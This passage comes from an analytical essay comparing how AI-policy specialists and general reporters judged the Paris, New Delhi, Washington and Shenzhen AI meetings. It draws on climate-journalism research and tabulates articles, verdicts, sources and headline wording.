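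The most relevant comparison is *Between Consensus and Denial* (Brüggemann and Engesser, 2014), a survey of journalists in five countries. Those who frequently wrote about climate were more united in accepting the scientific consensus, while scepticism persisted among those who wrote about it occasionally. The journalists' views were also connected to the sources they used. This supports Lean's argument that regular coverage changes what a reporter knows and whom they ask, but the study was about attitudes to climate science. A political reporter could accept all the science and still misjudge a summit, and an occasional climate writer might come from the business or travel desk rather than the political one.

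| Study | Material | What it compares |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reuters Institute | 427 articles on Copenhagen from 12 countries | Countries |
| Kunelius and Eide | 3,210 articles on Copenhagen from 19 countries | Countries |
| Lidberg | 247 articles on Copenhagen and 273 on Paris; five reporters, each interviewed twice | Two newspapers and two summits |
| Painter and colleagues | More than 500 articles on Paris from five countries | Older and newer news outlets |
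| Robbins and Wheatley | Interviews with 13 environment reporters | Specialists' own experiences in three countries |
| Brüggemann and Engesser | Survey of journalists in five countries | Frequent and occasional writers on climate |

Only the last of these studies comes close to comparing two kinds of reporter, and none compares their verdicts on a summit. Lidberg's five interviewees came from climate, environment and politics, but five people are too few for a useful comparison. Robbins and Wheatley acknowledge that their interviewees can't speak for journalists who cover other subjects. The evidence that specialists judge summits better is therefore mainly their own testimony, along with some well-documented mistakes in Glasgow.

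*Beyond false Balance* (2018) matched 936 climate articles to a survey of the journalists who wrote them. A similar study of a COP would be a better test of Lean's argument. It could use newspapers that sent both a climate correspondent and a political reporter, and record each writer's verdict, baseline and sources. If the two reporters on the same paper usually disagreed, and in the same direction from one paper to the next, Lean's argument would be much stronger. If they mostly agreed while papers in different countries disagreed, the reporter's country would explain the verdicts better than whether the reporter covered climate or politics.

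## How reporters have judged AI summits and leaders' talks

No published study appears to compare how AI specialists and general reporters judge the same diplomatic meeting. Studies of AI news more broadly suggest some mistakes to look for. The only other evidence is the coverage itself.

### What research on AI news shows

In *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype*, Nielsen describes a 2018 study that linked nearly 60% of British articles on AI to an industry product, initiative or announcement. A third of the sources came from industry, almost twice as many as from universities. He also cites a review of 30 studies, most of which found that journalists wrote about AI positively and in economic terms.

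In *Disappointment or hype?*, Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen (2026) found a more cautious tone in 208 articles from The New York Times, The Washington Post and The Wall Street Journal. Articles were more positive when only an AI tool's developers or sellers discussed it. The equivalent in summit coverage would be an article that quotes only the host government. But the 208 articles date from July 2021 to June 2022, before the release of ChatGPT and the first AI summit.

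The largest sample is in *The AI Regulation Agenda in Traditional Mass Media* by Trein, Maggetti and colleagues, who studied 8,608 articles published in France, Germany, Switzerland and the United States between January 2020 and July 2025. Articles about innovation and growth tended to favour self-regulation, while those about risk and ethics tended to favour stricter rules. The researchers didn't study how reporters judged summits, but the same split could easily affect those judgments. A voluntary declaration may seem sensible to a reporter who thinks of AI mainly as an industry and worthless to one who thinks of it mainly as a danger.

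Two studies suggest that specialised outlets are kinder to the industry. *Artificial Intelligence in Brazilian News* (2024) found that product coverage dominated two technology outlets even more than the rest of the press, and that these outlets mostly avoided social questions. It cites earlier research in which technology sites averaged 50 articles a day each, which leaves little time to question a press release. *Setting the AI Agenda* (2024) cites a finding that American articles on generative AI were more positive than those from other English-speaking countries, mostly because of specialised and local outlets.

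These results probably don't apply to newsletters on AI policy. A journalist who reviews chatbots and one who reads draft declarations are both AI specialists, but they have different sources and different reasons to be critical.

There may also be fewer independent judgments than articles. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (2024) cites research in which a small group of "AI alpha journalists" wrote a disproportionate share of the coverage. It is unclear whether an outlet's politics affects its coverage, since *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025) describes earlier results as mixed.

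The University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama* summarises a study which found that three newspapers portrayed AI as a power struggle between governments, companies, experts and citizens. Reporters who see AI this way will find a refusal to sign a summit statement more newsworthy than a weakened paragraph in it, as happened in Paris.

### Eight articles on three meetings

The comparison below uses eight articles on the Paris and New Delhi summits and the Washington talks of September 2026 to show how reporters' verdicts differ. The articles came from ordinary web searches. Each was chosen because it judges the meeting it covers and appeared in the same week as the others about that meeting. They are not a random sample, so they cannot show whether most reporters differ in the same way.

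For Paris, the specialist article is *The embarrassing failure of the Paris AI Summit*, from the AI policy newsletter Transformer. It is paired with Davies's *'Devoid of any meaning'*, from the technology section of the broadcaster Euronews. This is the weakest pairing because the searches returned no verdict on Paris from a political desk.

Specialist reporters wrote two of the articles on the New Delhi summit: Perrigo's *World Leaders Near Declaration on AI, Indian Government Says* (2026), for TIME, and Nolan's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026), for Fortune's AI team. The Independent's *Can India become the third pole in global AI dominance?* (2026) is the general article.

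The specialist article on Washington is Parekh (2026), in the weekly newsletter *AI*. The general articles are CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), from its politics section, and one from ABC News' business desk.

| Meeting | Article | Verdict | Baseline | Main sources | Agreed text examined? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Paris | Transformer (specialist) | "Embarrassing failure" | Earlier summits; forecasts of human-level AI within years | AI researchers and company heads | Yes, and compared with a leaked draft |
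| Paris | Davies (technology section) | Weak, according to experts | Existing harms; earlier summits | Researchers, a campaigner, a company head | Yes |
| New Delhi | Perrigo (specialist) | As much a trade fair as diplomacy | The series' original purpose | Policy researchers, officials, activists | No; it was not out yet |
| New Delhi | Nolan (specialist) | Big on investment, thin on binding commitments | Hopes that middle powers would gain influence | Academics, campaigners, officials | Yes |
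| New Delhi | The Independent (general) | Progress hard to quantify | India's ambition to rival the US and China | Indian developers, academics, politicians | Briefly |
| Washington | Parekh (specialist) | "Few AI outcomes" | What officials had suggested beforehand | Other news outlets | Apparently not |
| Washington | CBS News (general) | "No major breakthroughs", but useful steps | Risk that disputes escalate | Both governments, analysts | Yes, both governments' accounts |
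| Washington | ABC News (general) | Modest steps possible, major cooperation unlikely | The danger from AI | Academics, company heads, both governments | Yes, the American account |

### Where the verdicts differ

The two Paris articles differ more in tone than in substance. Transformer gave its own opinion, while Davies reported the views of others, who were nearly as negative. Jessica Galissaire of Renaissance Numérique told Davies that on fundamental rights the signatories had "just committed to talking more", though she welcomed the planned observatory on AI's energy use.

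Both articles also quote the same statement by Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who called the summit a "missed opportunity", so readers of both might have counted his view twice. He is not a neutral judge either, because he wanted the next summit to discuss how democracies could keep their lead in AI, which would suit an American AI company.

Transformer obtained a leaked draft of the declaration the week before the summit and asked experts about it, which gave it an advantage over most reporters. The computer scientist Stuart Russell called the draft's omission of catastrophic risks "negligence of an unprecedented magnitude". According to Transformer, the final statement was identical to the draft, so the experts' reactions still applied.

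Transformer read the text early, but its verdict was not entirely fair. It wrote that governments had spent the week doing "nothing", although nine countries had founded the platform for public interest AI. It also wrote that the Seoul promises were ignored "entirely" in Paris. The signatories did drop the risk thresholds, but they noted the earlier voluntary commitments in their statement.

In New Delhi, specialists and general reporters noticed the same change but reacted differently. Perrigo noted that the companies' new commitments did not overtly mention earlier efforts to coordinate governments on AI risk. Nolan quoted Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute, who said that many risks discussed in the corridors "didn't make it to the official outcome". The Independent saw a new focus on access and inclusion in the declaration. IAPS supports the specialists on the facts, though whether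 the change made the summit worse depends on the summit's purpose. It found that the declaration omitted frontier AI and that the company commitments focused much less on severe risks than those from Seoul.

The Independent was less accurate about the documents. It reported that the declaration "commits signatories" to spreading access to AI, and that companies had signed it. The endorsers only took note of a charter on access, and the companies signed separate voluntary commitments. Nolan explained that the companies promised to publish anonymised data on how people use their AI, and to improve testing in languages and cultures that developers tend to neglect.

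The Independent's coverage of money, though, was more useful than Nolan's, which reported the Indian pledges without comparing them with American spending. The Independent quoted Karan Girotra of Cornell Tech, who compared a $100 billion Indian pledge over ten years with the $800 billion that four American companies planned to spend in the next year. Two Indian groups had each pledged about $100 billion. Even if both spend it all within a decade, they will average about $20 billion a year, one fortieth of what the American companies planned to spend in the next year.

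Editing can add a verdict to a news agency report or remove one from its opening. Khaleej Times' *Global summit calls for 'secure, trustworthy and robust AI'* (2026) and Malay Mail (2026) published versions of the same agency story on 21 February. The Khaleej Times version includes criticism in its first sentence that the declaration was too generic to protect the public. The Malay Mail version opens with the call for trustworthy AI and no criticism, but soon adds that the text had no concrete commitments. Someone who read only the first sentence would get a different impression of the summit from each paper, and the reporters' expertise would not explain the difference.

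Timing probably explains why Parekh, a specialist, seems more sceptical in the Washington articles than the general reporters. He wrote that the AI hotline floated before the visit "was not clearly addressed". His newsletter was out by about 1am on Saturday in Washington, within hours of the White House's late-night fact sheet. The CBS article appeared that afternoon, after both governments had announced a channel for AI incidents. Parekh also linked his comment about few concrete outcomes to a Wall Street Journal article, so his verdict may have come partly from a general newspaper.

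Technology reporters disagreed about what mattered most. Stan (2026) led with trade in *Xi leaves Washington with trade truce extended to January* on 26 September. The same day, the technology section of The News International, a Pakistani newspaper, put AI first. Its article, *Was AI the real breakthrough at Xi-Trump summit?* (2026), cited analysts who thought the AI channel might matter more than the truce. Two days later, Stan led a second article with the AI dialogue and the incident channel.

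Specialists on China have also been divided. In *Triumph or Procrastination?* (Bresnick, Cooper and colleagues, 2026), five experts disagreed about the Washington summit. ChinaTalk's *Prestige on the Cheap* had endorsed a harsher view of the Beijing meeting in May, that its results "could have been an email". That verdict was reasonable at the time, but the September talks made it look premature.

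### Why Transformer was harsher than the defenders of Copenhagen

Of the eight articles, only Transformer's clearly supports the idea that AI specialists are harsher than general reporters. Even so, its harshness contrasts with climate journalism, where specialists such as Fiona Harvey defended the Copenhagen summit against general claims that it had failed. This may be because climate specialists compare a summit with earlier talks, while AI specialists compare it with the speed of the technology.

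Transformer judged the Paris summit against the expected speed of AI progress, citing Dario Amodei's prediction of human-level AI by 2027 and Demis Hassabis's warning that it could arrive within five years. METR's later figures on time horizons suggest that it was reasonable to worry about speed. Transformer also compared Paris with the earlier summits at Bletchley and Seoul, and Paris did badly by that standard too.

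| Baseline | Copenhagen climate summit, 2009 | Paris AI summit, 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Earlier talks | Progress compared with Kyoto | Mostly a retreat: risk thresholds disappeared and two major governments refused to sign |
| The problem itself | Failure to pledge large enough cuts | Failure: no new safety commitments while company heads expected human-level AI within years |

A climate specialist could defend Copenhagen and an AI specialist could condemn Paris while both used earlier talks as the baseline, so the baseline explains less about their verdicts than it first appears to. The two sets of talks were moving in different directions, at least on the subjects these specialists cared about. Someone who counted signatories or new projects would have found progress in Paris as well.

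Transformer seems to judge a meeting largely by whether governments take severe risks seriously, and its coverage of the United Nations is another reason to doubt that speed decides its verdicts. *The UN can take on AI without Trump* is fairly hopeful about the UN's 2025 discussions, even though they didn't limit AI development either. It praised countries other than the United States for a "surprising awareness of the AI reality", and quoted the British minister David Lammy, who said that superintelligence was "on the horizon". By contrast, the Paris summit's chief organiser, Anne Bouverot, had dismissed existential risks as "science fiction".

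Transformer is open about this view. In *Kimi K3 is no reason for China panic*, published there, Hashim argued that the United States should keep trying to slow China's AI development, but that the "ultimate goal" should be an agreement between the two countries. Anyone with that goal will probably be disappointed by a dialogue that sets no limits. Transformer's publisher, Tarbell, also runs a fellowship for AI reporters, according to Hashim's *We're all behind The Curve*.

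An AI specialist can treat the loss of safety language as an improvement, where Transformer would treat it as a failure. In *Global AI Summit Shows Optimism* (2026), the AI education company DeepLearning.AI praised the New Delhi summit for turning from "theoretical hazards" to spreading AI's benefits. Its founder, Andrew Ng, has long played down the risk of an AI catastrophe.

AI specialists disagree about how dangerous the technology is, which may be the most important difference from climate reporting. Journalists who often write about climate mostly accept the scientific consensus, as Brüggemann and Engesser found, so their disagreements about a COP are mainly about diplomacy. With an AI summit, a reader needs to know the writer's view of the danger before treating the verdict as expert opinion.

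A writer can also judge a summit against two baselines and give a verdict for each. Tech Policy Press' *India's AI Summit Could Prove to Be New Delhi's Lost Opportunity* calls the summit a "big success" for attracting investment but a "lost opportunity" to change the global debate about AI. This is more useful than a single verdict because a reader who cares about only one aim can ignore the verdict on the other.

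### From a headline to what was agreed

The Shenzhen meeting of November 2026 gives readers good practice in comparing news reports because the leaders published no joint text on AI. On the day they met, Euronews' technology desk published *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). Ng's general report in The Straits Times described hand-holding, a brief hug and unresolved disputes over chips. BigGo Finance reported in its headline that the leaders had agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI. These accounts don't contradict each other, since a president can reject global rules and still want national ones, but someone who read only one of them would have a poor idea of the meeting.

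Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, first publicly described the agreement on military AI the next day, so neither Euronews nor The Straits Times could have led with it. Headlines about the agreement then made several different claims.

| Headline | Who made the claim, according to the headline | What humans would do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Udinmwen, version for sharing on social media | Nobody named | Stay "in charge of military AI" |
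| Udinmwen, version for Apple News | The US government | "Always be involved" in military decisions made by AI |
| Udinmwen, version for browser tabs | Nobody named | Take part in launching "major military strikes" |
| AsiaOne | Bessent | Be involved in military AI decisions |

The first three belong to the same article, although being in charge is a stronger role than being involved. Of the three, only the browser version adds that neither side had explained how the pledge would work.

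A reader who wants to know what the leaders agreed can start by checking who made the claim. The News International's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans* (2026) attributes it to Bessent in the first sentence but not in the headline. Bessent described the agreement as one of the main achievements of his own president's trip, so he had a reason to make it sound substantial.

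The reader can next check Bessent's wording. He spoke of humans being "involved", so "in charge" came from the headline writer. The reader can then look for the same commitment in a text from each government, but neither published one. A fair headline would therefore be "Bessent says Trump and Xi agreed humans should be involved in military AI decisions", and the first paragraph would say that neither government had published a text.

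The same search can also turn up results that a headline leaves out. Stan's first headline about the Washington talks mentioned the trade truce but not AI. The summary under it mentioned "first AI talks", although there had already been a round in Geneva in 2024. Both governments' texts record the dialogue and the incident channel.
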